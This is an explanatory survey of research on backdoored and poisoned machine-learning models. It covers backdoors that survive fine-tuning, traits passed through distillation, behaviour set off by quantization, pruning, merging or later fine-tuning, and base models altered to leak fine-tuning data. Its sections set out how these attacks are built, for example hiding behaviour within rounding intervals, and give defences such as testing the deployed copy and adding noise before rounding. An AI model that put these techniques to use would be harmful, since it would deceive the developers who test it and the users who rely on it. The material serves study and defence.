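Earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive later training is mixed. Souly and colleagues cite one study in which gibberish backdoors survived, but its larger models were trained on too little text to be realistic. They also cite Hubinger and colleagues, who found that backdoors persisted better in larger models but had planted them after the original training. An outsider can plant a backdoor with little effort, but how often it reaches a finished product is unknown.

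### Why honest training can leave a backdoor alone

Fine-tuning cannot change layers that the user has frozen, so if the part of the network that recognises the trigger is in one of them, the derived model inherits it unchanged. Even when every layer is trainable, a backdoor can survive for the same reason as other inherited weaknesses: fine-tuning makes only small changes to the weights.

The new data also rarely contain the trigger, and a small example shows why that matters. Suppose a model computes a score w₁a + w₂τ, where a is an ordinary feature and τ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. Training changes each weight by

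learning rate × error × that weight's input.

The input to w₂ is τ, which is 0 in every clean example, so training on clean examples never changes w₂. If the publisher set w₂ to 5, it will still be 5 after a million clean examples.

In real networks, a weight rarely serves the trigger alone. If clean pictures also give that weight a small input, say 0.1 instead of 0, training on them will change it. Training may lower the weight, in which case the user weakens the backdoor without knowing it was there, or it may raise the weight. Whether a backdoor survives therefore depends on how much it shares with the ordinary task and on whether training for that task raises or lowers the shared weights.

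### From stickers on signs to faces not yet enrolled

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration of a backdoor, using traffic signs. They trained models on images of American signs, some of which had a sticker on the sign and a false label. One model read more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. It also misread a real stop sign near their office after they put a yellow Post-it note on it. Another model, trained to give a random wrong answer for any sign with the sticker, classified only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly.

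The next experiment simulated a user adapting the American model to Swedish signs. The user froze the convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish pictures. The derived model classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker. A Swedish model derived from a base model without the backdoor scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on stickered ones, so the sticker alone explains little of the drop.

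The backdoor survived, but in a much weaker form. Gu and colleagues found that certain neurons in the last convolutional layer responded only to the sticker, and that they still did so in the Swedish model. But the user had replaced the layers that turned this signal into a wrong answer. The new layers were trained on images that did not activate those neurons, so the sticker confused the model without producing the attacker's chosen answer. When the publisher made the neurons respond 20 times as strongly, accuracy fell to 45.1% on stickered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract is for this strengthened version.

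*Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that needs no sticker. The trigger is one particular input, such as the attacker's face, along with slightly blurred or noisy versions of it. The publisher changes a small number of weights so that the attacker's and victim's pictures match in the features that matter most for telling people apart. The publisher doesn't need to know what classifier the user will add, what data they have or how many layers they will retrain.

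Ji and colleagues tested the attack on face recognition, speech recognition, skin cancer screening and automated steering. In the face system, the attacker passed as the chosen person 97% of the time. In the skin cancer system, 73% of the altered models worked against every system design the team tried. The alterations were hard to notice in ordinary use. In speech recognition, they changed accuracy on other inputs by less than 0.2 percentage points. The team attributes this to the size of the networks, since millions of weights leave room to change one answer without disturbing the others. A backdoor built around one face helps only the person with that face, unlike one triggered by a sticker, which works for anyone who has the sticker.

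Their survey of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, found that 2,220 of the 16,167 machine learning projects active in 2016 used at least one of five popular image models. Such wide reuse is a reason a publisher might plant a backdoor in a model.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, found a way to keep both the sticker and control over the answer. With an honest base model, the intruder at the lock had to alter her picture x until its features T(x) matched Alice's, so that the firm's own layers g would name her as Alice. A dishonest publisher can alter T instead, so that any picture with the trigger on it gets roughly Alice's features:

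T(x with trigger) ≈ T(Alice), and therefore g(T(x with trigger)) ≈ g(T(Alice)).

The firm trains g to answer "Alice" when it receives Alice's features. The better it does this job, the more reliably the backdoor works.

The base model doesn't need a label for Alice, because the publisher ties the trigger to her features rather than her name. Yao and colleagues call this a latent backdoor. It has no effect until a firm adds Alice to the list of employees its model recognizes, which links those features to her name. Testing the base model's outputs can't expose the backdoor, because the base model never outputs "Alice".

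With at most 50 pictures of the target, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% of the time on traffic signs, faces and irises. With one picture, it succeeded 92.4% of the time on faces but only 46.6% on digits. In a more realistic test, the team planted the backdoor in a face model using iris images cropped from five online photographs of the target. They then adapted the model to recognise the irises of eight volunteers, who had photographed their own eyes with their phones, and the trigger worked 90.8% of the time.

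In the face experiment, the model derived from the altered base identified 91.8% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 97.4% for a model built on an unaltered base. A firm that had only the altered base could not make this comparison. A backdoor aimed at an office employee works only in systems that list her, while one aimed at a well-known politician could work in many. Planting backdoors for nine politicians in one model lowered the success rate from nearly 100% to 60%.

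With the trigger planted at layer 14 of 16, retraining any earlier layer cut the attack's success rate to 0%. The team had trouble planting the trigger much earlier in the network, though they thought an attacker with more data and computing power might manage it. The model's publisher can undermine this defence by recommending that users freeze the layers that carry the backdoor, and a firm with few pictures loses accuracy if it ignores that advice. A backdoor might also survive fine-tuning of every layer if the training is as short and gentle as in the experiment with ants and bees.

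### When repeated fine-tuning makes a model forget

Further training could erase a backdoor, because a neural network trained on something new gets worse at what it learned before. Many published attacks measured success only at release, so their results don't show whether the backdoor survives later training.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested whether backdoors survive fine-tuning in three small language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. They planted backdoors that made a model refuse to answer if the trigger appeared when it was asked whether a film review was positive. They then fine-tuned the model twice, as an honest user might, first on clean film reviews and then on mathematics and programming mixed with some clean reviews. The table shows how often the trigger worked in the 1.5-billion-weight model.

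| How the attacker made the backdoor | At release | After clean reviews | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed trigger of rare words | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| A trigger chosen to be easy to learn | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| A direct edit to the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| A trigger chosen to persist | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The objection holds for the fixed trigger. Its success rate also fell in the 1-billion-weight model, from 87% to 4% and then 2%. The edited weights barely changed, but the backdoor they created worked only about half the time to begin with. The trigger chosen to persist kept a success rate of at least 99% in all three models.

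The persistent trigger's design relies on the weights that a backdoor shares with the ordinary task. A gradient gives the change to each weight that would reduce an error. If the gradients for the ordinary task and the backdoor point in similar directions, training on clean data for the task also strengthens the backdoor. Cui and colleagues measured this similarity on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), and found 0.20 for the fixed trigger and 0.60 for the persistent one. After fine-tuning on clean reviews, the fixed trigger worked 70% of the time in the smallest model, and the persistent trigger worked 100% of the time.

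A similarity of 0.20 is still positive, so the fixed trigger might seem to benefit from honest training too. The paper's mathematics allows for its decline. The upper limit on the backdoor's error after fine-tuning has the form

error before + penalty − gain,

where the penalty grows with the square of the distance the weights move, and the gain grows with that distance times the similarity. Suppose the penalty is 0.4 and the gain equals the similarity. At 0.60 the limit falls by 0.2, so the backdoor must get no worse. At 0.20 the limit rises by 0.2, and the backdoor may fade.

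The first round of fine-tuning was a milder test than Cui and colleagues suggest. They describe clean training on the attacker's chosen task as her worst case, but she had tuned the trigger to that task, so by the paper's own theory the training should have helped her. A harder test left film reviews out of the second round. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, the trigger's success rate then fell to 67% and accuracy on film reviews fell to 81%. Mixing the old reviews back in restored them to 100% and 88%. Freezing part of the model kept the trigger at 100% and accuracy on reviews at 95%, but the model scored only 9.8% on programming. Users who try to preserve the abilities they want may therefore also preserve a backdoor they don't know about.

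The persistent backdoor also weakened the model's mathematics. After both rounds, the 1.5-billion-weight model that carried it scored 41%, against 59% for a model without any backdoor, and a careful user might notice the difference. The study's largest model was also far smaller than those most people use in late 2026.

In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used backdoors to give four somewhat larger models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, useful behaviours that they wanted to last. For example, a secret phrase might make a model refuse unsafe requests or state who made it. These behaviours often survived further training on general instructions, but training on program code weakened some of them. The researchers warn that the behaviours can also weaken if new training data contains competing system instructions, which are the standing directions a developer gives a model.

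Retraining is therefore likely to remove a backdoor when the attacker used a plain trigger, the user trains every layer, and the new data differ from the task to which the trigger was tied. The backdoor is likely to survive when the user freezes the layers that carry it, the user keeps training on the old task, or the attacker designed the trigger to last. The lock firm, with its few hundred pictures and one new layer, is more exposed than a firm with enough data to retrain everything thoroughly. Neither firm can tell from its own training how much protection it has gained, because that depends on how the attacker made the backdoor.

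### Traits that pass through generated data

A developer can also copy a model's behaviour without its weights through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. Developers often use distillation to build a small, cheap model from a large one. It also seems a good way to leave unwanted behaviour behind, since a developer can read the teacher's outputs and delete anything suspicious.

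In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up traits from a teacher model's outputs even after suspicious outputs are deleted, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Experimenters tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune the student on the rest. The student then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a student can also pick up a teacher's misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against its developers' intentions.

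Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Suppose fine-tuning the teacher to express a love of cats raised two of its weights by 0.1 and 0.2. On a certain list of numbers, raising either weight by some amount raises the output by the same amount, so the teacher's output is 0.3 higher than the student's. Training the student to match the teacher's output, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises each of the same two weights in the student by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If the second weight also affects how the model answers questions about cats, this training moves the student slightly towards expressing a love of cats.

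In a student with a different starting point, the same weight might have nothing to do with cats. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models that started from different random weights. Even with a shared start, the argument implies only that the student moves towards the teacher overall, so a particular trait may not transfer.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that most of the trait the student learns lies along a single direction in the model's internal features. Removing that direction from a trained student suppressed the preference, and adding it to an untrained model produced the preference without fine-tuning.

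Later work has shown that traits transfer much more strongly when teacher and student share a base, but can also transfer without one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of number experiments on small models. They counted a student as affected if it favoured the animal more than every comparison student trained on neutral numbers. When teacher and student came from the same 160-million-weight model, 97% of students were affected, and the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points among them. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, 19% were affected, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. The largest rise between such models was 61 points, so an attacker who could make many attempts might occasionally get a strong effect. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction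 Drift* (2026) also found much weaker transfer between different models.

How often the teacher uses each number carries part of the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In the 160-million-weight models, the random lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. In another family of models, with a billion weights, they passed on 5% to 36%.

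Researchers still dispute how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that in the open models they tested, it depended on an adapter of the right size and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. One model chose wolves 8.9% of the time before training and 50.4% afterward when the system instruction matched the one used in training, but only 12.9% afterward with no system instruction. The instruction acted much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had designed it as one. Tang and colleagues later produced the effect with full fine-tuning in a 160-million-weight model, so an adapter isn't always necessary. But when the teacher and student were different models from that family, their strongest results often came after long training that made the students worse at language, which a developer would probably notice.

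An attacker could use the effect by publishing a dataset generated with an altered version of a popular base model. Developers who build on the same base model would be the most exposed. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) modified the method to use ordinary text and passed preferences between model families. Success depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of examples.

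A developer who distils from generated numbers or similar data can reduce the risk by choosing a teacher with a different base model. This helps less when the student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word. Tang and colleagues found that, in this kind of distillation, sharing a base did not consistently improve transfer, and the teacher's preference for an animal passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. The student's training text never mentioned the animal, but the teacher's probabilities covered every word in the vocabulary, including the animal's name.

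## Behaviour that changes when a model is fine-tuned, compressed or merged

The backdoors described so far work from the day of release, so anyone who tests the published file has some chance of finding them. But deployers often run a modified copy of that file. The office lock runs a fine-tuned and rounded copy of the university laboratory's model, and the laboratory has never tested that copy.

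The testing-deployment gap is the difference in behaviour between the model someone tested and the model that runs. It can arise by accident, because fine-tuning, compression and merging all change a model's weights. An attacker can also create it deliberately by planting behaviour that appears only after someone else makes such a change. Whoever deploys the model may be unable to tell which has happened, since in both cases the model passes its tests and then behaves differently. Researchers can distinguish the two by putting a clean model and a tampered one through the same step and comparing the results.

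### Changes that nobody planned

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, a team led by Xiangyu Qi reported that fine-tuning can weaken this safety training even when the new data are harmless. In *Watch Your Steps* (2026), Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues measured this effect as a baseline for an attack. They fine-tuned two small chat models from Meta's Llama 3.2 family, each on four harmless public datasets, and counted how many harmful requests the models answered.

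| Fine-tuning data | Model with 1 billion weights | Model with 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 4.4% |
| General instructions | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| Programming | 32.6% | 42.7% |
| Mathematics | 19.8% | 24.2% |
| Biomedical questions | 8.8% | 22.5% |

Training on any of the four datasets made the larger model less safe, and after training on the programming data it answered nearly ten times as many harmful requests as before. Training on two of the datasets made the smaller model slightly safer. One likely cause of the drops in safety is that such datasets contain very few refusals, but that would not explain the two improvements.

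Some fine-tuned models refuse more than their base does. In *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 120 harmful requests to a Llama 3.1 chat model with 8 billion weights, which answered ten. A version fine-tuned for programming answered four, and one fine-tuned for several languages answered two. Programming data was associated with stronger refusals here but weaker ones in another experiment, so a firm can't predict the effect from the subject of its data.

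Quantization tends to be gentler. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite a systematic study which found that rounding weights to 4 bits largely preserved trustworthiness, although good scores on ordinary tasks could conceal the risks that remained. Abilities suffer mainly when the rounding is severe. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) report that a model with 8 billion weights scored 65.6% on a test of general knowledge at full precision, 65.5% at about 6 bits per weight and 52.5% at about 2 bits. (They had tampered with this model, but they attribute the loss at 2 bits largely to the rounding.)

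### Two weights that round to the same number

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight and answers "yes" if the result is above 1.05. If quantization rounds the weight to the nearest multiple of 0.5, weights of 0.90 and 1.20 both become 1.0. With an input of 1, the model answers "no" if its weight is 0.90 and "yes" if its weight is 1.20, but after rounding it answers "no" in both cases. A tester who saw the 1.20 model answer "yes" would therefore be wrong to expect the same answer from the quantized copy.

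Every weight between 0.75 and 1.25 rounds to 1.0. These weights form an equivalence class, a set of different originals that all turn into the same copy. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) define the class for a whole model:

E(M) = {M′ : Q(M′) = Q(M)}

Here M is the original model, Q is the rounding procedure, and M′ is any model that rounds to the same copy as M. Each weight has its own interval, and any combination of values from those intervals belongs to the class.

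Dardini and colleagues prove that models in the same class can behave differently. They choose an input and a weight that affects the output for that input, then move the weight within its interval. This changes the output but not the rounded copy. If the original decision was close, the answer can flip, as it did in the toy example.

Testing the original model therefore cannot guarantee how the converted copy will behave. If nobody has tampered with the model, the two usually still agree, because the rounding errors vary in direction and mostly cancel, as the intruder's random pixel changes did. The errors matter much more if they all shift the output in the same direction.

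An attacker can control the rounding errors by working backwards. She first trains a model that misbehaves, then works out how far each weight can move without changing the rounded copy. Finally, she trains the model to behave well while keeping every weight within its range. In the toy example, she wants the rounded copy to answer "no", so she starts with a weight of 0.90 and raises it to 1.20 before publishing. The published model answers "yes", but the answer changes back to "no" when the user rounds the weight.

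### A popular compressed format

GGUF is a file format that the programs llama.cpp and Ollama use to run language models on ordinary computers. Egashira and colleagues studied GGUF's most widely used family of rounding schemes, which by their count covers more than 70,000 shared models and 100 million downloads.

These schemes are harder to attack than the toy one because they choose a step for each small block of weights, to keep the block's total error low, instead of using a fixed step. Moving one weight can change the step, and with it the rounding of every other weight in the block, so the attacker can't calculate exact intervals. Egashira and colleagues estimated the intervals cautiously instead. They froze the weights with the most influence on the step and let each of the others move only towards its rounded value. Under that rule, 0.90 could rise to 1.0 but not to 1.20. On simpler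 schemes, where they could calculate both, the cautious intervals were three to four times smaller than the exact ones. They were still wide enough for the attack, because a model has billions of weights to adjust.

They tested three harmful behaviours on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. Each doctored file targeted nine GGUF formats at once.

| What they measured | Honest original | Doctored original | Its nine compressed copies |
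|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code in which a scanner found no security flaw | 71.5% | 100% | 11.3–44.4% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9–85.9% |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1–31.7% |

The largest changes in any one format were 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for the inserted name and 30.1 for refusals. At full precision, the tampered model wrote safer code than the untampered one, so a buyer comparing the two would have picked the tampered model. General ability also showed little sign of the tampering, except at 2 bits, where rounding visibly damages any model.

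The attack could also remove safety training. The doctored versions of four small chat models answered between 0% and 14.7% of harmful requests, while their 4-bit copies answered between 75% and 93.7%.

The person who compresses a model is often an honest volunteer who follows the normal procedure and uploads GGUF copies for others to use. The attacker never touches the harmful copy. Scanning that copy for malicious code wouldn't help, because the harmful behaviour comes from the weights.

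The method was less reliable on two other compression schemes, HQQ and GPTQ. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the share of generated code without detected flaws still fell from 88.4% to 13.0% with HQQ and from 96.0% to 42.6% with GPTQ. But the McDonald's behaviour appeared in little more than 1% of answers with either scheme.

### What happens if the attacker guesses the wrong format

Dardini and colleagues doctored two English-to-Ukrainian translation models, each with a little over a billion weights, so that the compressed copies would swap friend and enemy in military messages. For example, "enemy confirmed" at a map position would become "ally confirmed" in Ukrainian.

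At full precision, neither model inverted any friend-or-foe terms in the test. After rounding to 8 bits, one model inverted 55.96% of them and the other 83.32%. At 4 bits, they inverted 82.27% and 85.02%. Conversion also lowered a standard translation quality score by 2 to 6 points, which a strict acceptance test might have caught. The messages came from templates and the team ran each experiment only once, so the percentages could easily shift in a repeat, although a jump from zero to more than half is harder to attribute to chance.

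In these results, the attacker knew which format the user would choose. When the team prepared an attack for 8-bit rounding and then used a common 4-bit format called NF4, success against one model fell from 86% to 5%. Against the other, it fell from 84% to 46% in NF4, but to 5% in two other 4-bit formats. Success therefore depends on where each format places its rounding boundaries, rather than on the number of bits alone.

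An unusual format therefore offers some protection, but it is not dependable. Disguising fewer of the model's layers raised the figure from 46% to 72%, and one file in the GGUF attack covered nine formats.

### A trusted base model with a doctored adapter

An attacker may not need to modify the base model to exploit quantization. Li, Zhu and colleagues built adapters that behave well on the full-precision version of a trusted base model and badly on the quantized version. The attack is possible because anyone with the public weights can calculate how rounding will change them.

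Suppose a base model has a weight of 1.20 and answers "yes" when that weight is above 0.95. Rounding turns the weight into 1.0, which still gives a "yes". Now suppose an adapter subtracts 0.10 from the weight. The result is 1.10 on the original base, which gives a "yes", but 0.90 on the rounded base, which gives a "no". A firm could test the base model at both precisions, and the adapter on the original base, and miss the fault, because it appears only when the adapter is used with the rounded base.

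The experiments covered three tasks in which other software acts on the model's answer. A moderation adapter marked a chosen category of unsafe content as safe, an adapter for financial news labelled negative reports as neutral, and an adapter that selects which software function to call chose the wrong one. The subject of the input was enough to trigger these errors, without any special phrase.

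The attacker has to know the base model and the quantization methods in common use, but not which method the victim will choose. The adapters misbehaved under all five methods the team tried, and under settings not included in the training. Deleting an adapter's smallest weights left most of the misbehaviour in place. The attack depends entirely on the victim testing the adapter only at full precision, and never testing it on the quantized base.

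### When the user's own training sets off the behaviour

Rounding follows a public rule, but an attacker can't know what data a stranger will use for fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore simulated fine-tuning while training the doctored model. They repeatedly fine-tuned a temporary copy for 50 steps on general instructions, measured how strongly it misbehaved, and adjusted the original so that later copies would misbehave more. They also penalised changes in the original's behaviour. Finally, they added random noise to the weights as a substitute for kinds of fine-tuning they could not foresee, and trained the model to misbehave under that noise too.

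In one test, where the planted behaviour was again to mention McDonald's, the model with 1 billion weights did so in 0.3% of its answers at release. After honest fine-tuning, the rate was 11.3% with programming data, 27.5% with mathematics and 48.3% with biomedical questions. It was only 0.1% with general instructions, which teach the model to give ordinary answers and so counteract the planted behaviour. Rehearsing on the dataset that the user later chose worked less well for the attacker than rehearsing on general instructions.

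In another test, the attack was designed to make fine-tuning remove the safety training. The doctored model with 3 billion weights answered 3.1% of harmful requests at release and 89.9% after fine-tuning on programming data. The untampered model reached 42.7% after the same fine-tuning, so the attack accounts for only a little over half of the rise. The attack had a much larger effect with mathematics data, where the doctored model reached 94.7% and the untampered one 24.2%.

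Judging by Gloaguen and colleagues' figures, the attack depends heavily on the user's choices, although they describe it as robust to them. With the standard settings and biomedical data, the McDonald's attack had an average success rate of 43.6% over five runs. This fell to 8.8% when the user trained an adapter instead of every weight, to 0.6% when the user doubled the learning rate, and to 0.4% with a simpler procedure for updating the weights. However, the standard settings are close to the defaults of a widely used training tool, so many users would never change them. An attacker who publishes a popular model also needs only some of its users to be vulnerable. The rehearsals take a lot of computing power, which is why the experiments stopped at models with 3 billion weights.

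For image encoders, researchers disagree about how much the attacker has to know. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues doctored CLIP using only ImageNet, a public collection of photographs, for the rehearsals. A faint pattern added to a picture produced the attacker's chosen answer less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% of the time afterwards, on five datasets that the attacker had not used. These tests trained only an adapter by default, but the pattern still worked 96.5% of the time after full fine-tuning in one experiment. Li, Wang and colleagues say that the attacker needs no knowledge of the user's task. But the chosen answer in each test was a category from the user's own dataset, so the attacker presumably has to guess at least one category that the user will include.

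In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) found that four earlier attacks often failed when the user fine-tuned the whole encoder on a different kind of image. The success rate of their own attack rose from 0.01% at release to 87% after full fine-tuning on aerial and satellite images. But the attacker had to anticipate the type of task and the target category, "parking lot", and collect similar images in advance.

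This attack can fail if the attacker makes a seemingly small mistake about the user's task. Jin and colleagues prepared one encoder with photographs of house numbers. When the user fine-tuned it on handwritten digits instead, the trigger changed the answer to the attacker's choice in only 0.04% of pictures, even though both tasks involve reading digits.

### Pruning and other ways of simplifying a model

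Users can also compress a model by pruning it, which means setting some of its weights to zero, or by low-rank compression, which treats a layer's weights as a sum of simple patterns and drops the weakest ones. An attacker can use the part that the user will remove to suppress the backdoor until the model is compressed. For example, if the correct answer scores 2.5 higher than the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, and the weakest patterns contribute 3 to that difference, then dropping them makes the attacker's answer score 0.5 higher, so the model outputs it.

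In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) tested this on a ten-class image classifier, using a white square as the trigger. Reducing the last layer from ten patterns to eight raised the attack's success rate from 10.1%, about chance, to 96.2%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 85.9% to 85.1%.

An ordinary backdoor trained for comparison worked 97.0% of the time both before and after compression. Relying on compression therefore lets the attacker conceal the backdoor, while lowering its success rate by less than one percentage point.

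The attack was much less stealthy on Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft. Pruning 20% of the weights raised the attack's success rate from 32.0% to 99.3%, but a backdoor that works about a third of the time before pruning is not well hidden. Pruning also cut the model's accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.0% to 64.5%, which most users would notice.

The attacker has to anticipate roughly how much the user will compress, because a small enough change cannot set off the backdoor. Evans and Tanner show that a prediction can change only if

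lead ≤ √2 × L × size of the change in the weights,

where L measures how strongly the model's scores respond to changes in its weights. For one picture, the lead was 2.55 and they estimated L at about 564, so the weights had to move by at least 2.55 ÷ (√2 × 564) ≈ 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights moved them by only 0.0020, and the answer was safe. It actually changed at 17%. Between those two levels, the formula gives no guarantee either way. The calculation also has to be repeated for every picture, so it would be hard to certify a whole product this way.

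### When a safe model meets another safe model

Merging makes one model from several that share a base by combining the changes that fine-tuning made to each. If a base weight of 0.500 became 0.503 in one model and 0.507 in another, averaging gives 0.505. Merging needs no training data and little computing power, which makes it popular with hobbyists and small developers. Chen and colleagues count more than 160 merged models descended from a single 7-billion-weight model in the Qwen family.

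One model was doctored so that it refused every harmful request in the test, with or without the trigger phrase. When it was merged with one or two clean models, using three common methods, the merged models answered between 86% and 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The base models had 8 to 9 billion weights, so this is a more demanding test than most of the fine-tuning experiments.

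Chen and colleagues explain the result geometrically. In the space of possible weights, a boundary separates models that refuse a triggered request from models that answer it. If merging moves the weights by at most a distance ρ, a model that refuses on its own but answers after merging must lie within ρ of that boundary. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to leave a model that close, so the attacker has to move it there deliberately.

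The attacker does not need to know the merging method or the other models, as long as they come from the same base model as hers. During training, she simulates merging with artificial models, which she adjusts to suppress the backdoor as strongly as possible. Without that adjustment, the attack succeeded at most 12.5% of the time. An older backdoor, designed to survive merging and then adapted to this task, succeeded less than 50% of the time in every case.

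Once merged, the attacked Llama models answered 8% to 18% of harmful requests even without the trigger, compared with 2.5% for a merge without the attack. A developer who tested the merged model's refusals might notice that it had become less safe than the models it was made from.

### Testing and repairing the copy that runs

The most direct remedy is to rerun the security tests on the final model, in the format and with the adapters that customers will use. Dardini and colleagues say this would have exposed the planted behaviour in every experiment they ran. The lock firm should test the 8-bit file on the lock's own chip. If the firm later moves to 4 bits or adds an adapter, the earlier results no longer apply.

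Comparing the model before and after conversion also helps. Li, Zhu and colleagues propose running an adapter on the same inputs with the full-precision and quantized base, checking both sets of answers against the correct ones, and flagging any group of inputs where conversion adds more errors than the owner can tolerate. Checking each group matters because an attack on one category of unsafe content might hardly change the overall average. Gloaguen and colleagues found that a few hundred training steps were enough to reveal behaviour triggered by fine-tuning, so a user can test for it before the full run finishes.

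Ordinary tests can find insecure code, swapped enemies and lost refusals, because these show up in ordinary use of the converted model. The effects of the merging and pruning attacks, and of those on image encoders, appear only when someone supplies the right trigger phrase or pattern, so testing the final model is necessary but may not be enough. Specialised detectors can work better on the final model, though. Chen and colleagues tested one that tries to pick out triggered requests. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 50 to 57 on the doctored models and 94 to 100 on the merged models.

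Repaired models also need retesting after further fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues applied a repair method that cut their attack's success rate to below 4%, but further benign fine-tuning raised it again, to as high as 47%.

Adding a little random noise to the weights before rounding them is a simpler defence against the quantization attack. The attack works only if the weights stay inside chosen intervals, and noise pushes some of them out. In the first toy example, noise that moves 1.20 to 1.30 makes it round to 1.5 instead of 1.0, so the quantized copy outputs "yes", as the original did. A model that hasn't been tampered with doesn't depend on these intervals, so a small amount of noise does it little harm.

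Egashira and colleagues found that adding noise to the weights restored the security of code generated by GGUF copies to about the level of the untampered model. A typical change of 0.001 per weight worked for a model with 3 billion weights but began to damage one with 8 billion, for which 0.0001 was enough. They found these levels by trying several on each model, and they know of no way to calculate them in advance. Repeating those trials would be difficult for a volunteer who compresses hundreds of models. A firm that can measure whether the noise has worked could already have found the fault by testing the compressed copy.

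Dardini and colleagues also suggest including quantization in a model's security training to give an attacker less room to hide a difference, but they have not tested this against their attack. Adding noise can backfire when the user doesn't know which kind of attack to expect. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend adding noise or quantizing as a way to provoke, with little compute, behaviour that would otherwise appear only after fine-tuning, so a step that prevents harmful behaviour in one tampered model may trigger it in another.

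## Base models altered to leak the data used for fine-tuning

The tampering described so far makes a derived model give wrong or harmful answers. A publisher can also alter a base model so that models derived from it leak their private training data. Suppose the lock firm makes a support chatbot by fine-tuning a public language model on 5,000 customers' questions and its staff's replies. The data never leave the firm's computers, but the base model's publisher may still be able to recover many of the questions by chatting with the bot.

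### What a model memorises

The underlying weakness is memorisation. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to each text in its training data, sometimes so far that the model can reproduce the text. If a customer's question is 20 tokens long and the model gives each correct next token a probability of 0.5, the chance of producing the whole question is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If fine-tuning raises the probability per token to 0.9, the chance becomes 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attacker who could make the model start writing customers' questions would then need about eight attempts, on average, to get this one.

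Recovering training text in this way is called extraction. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) counts a text as memorised if it appears in the fine-tuning data and some prompt makes the model produce it with high probability. Membership inference is a more modest attack that tests whether the training data included a record the attacker already has. Even so, if a clinic trained a model on the records of its HIV patients, confirming that one man's record was among them would reveal his diagnosis. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes how attackers combine the two attacks by generating many candidate texts and then using membership inference to pick out those that were in the training data.

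A model can memorise text at any stage of training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes experiments in which fine-tuning ChatGPT made it reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. In that case the person doing the fine-tuning extracted the developer's data, whereas a developer who alters a base model can extract the data that others use to fine-tune it.

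How much data ordinary fine-tuning leaks depends heavily on the method. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models*, the detection rate was 83% when fine-tuning updated every weight and 1.5% when it trained only an adapter. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* likewise found adapters highly resistant to extraction. An altered base model can undo this protection, so a firm that trains only an adapter may still leak its data.

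### How a publisher gets the questions out

In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a publisher who controls the base model only until its release. A firm then fine-tunes the model in private on data it chooses and puts the result online. The publisher can send messages to the fine-tuned model and read its replies, but can't see its weights or output probabilities.

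Fine-tuning data for a chatbot consist of queries, which are users' questions or requests, and answers. Some training software trains the model to predict both, so the model memorises queries too. These are hard to extract because a chatbot normally writes only answers. Before release, the publisher therefore trains the base model to respond to a secret instruction by writing out a query from its training data. At that point the model can repeat only the publisher's own queries. After the firm fine-tunes the model, the same instruction produces the firm's queries, because the publisher has tied it to whatever queries the model has learned most recently rather than to fixed texts.

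The publisher can also specify a query's first word. A few words, such as "What" and "Write", begin a large share of queries, so the search is manageable. If the firm doesn't disclose its base model, the publisher can identify it through a second planted behaviour, in which the model answers a meaningless word with a meaningless reply. Two derived models gave the expected reply 99% and 81% of the time.

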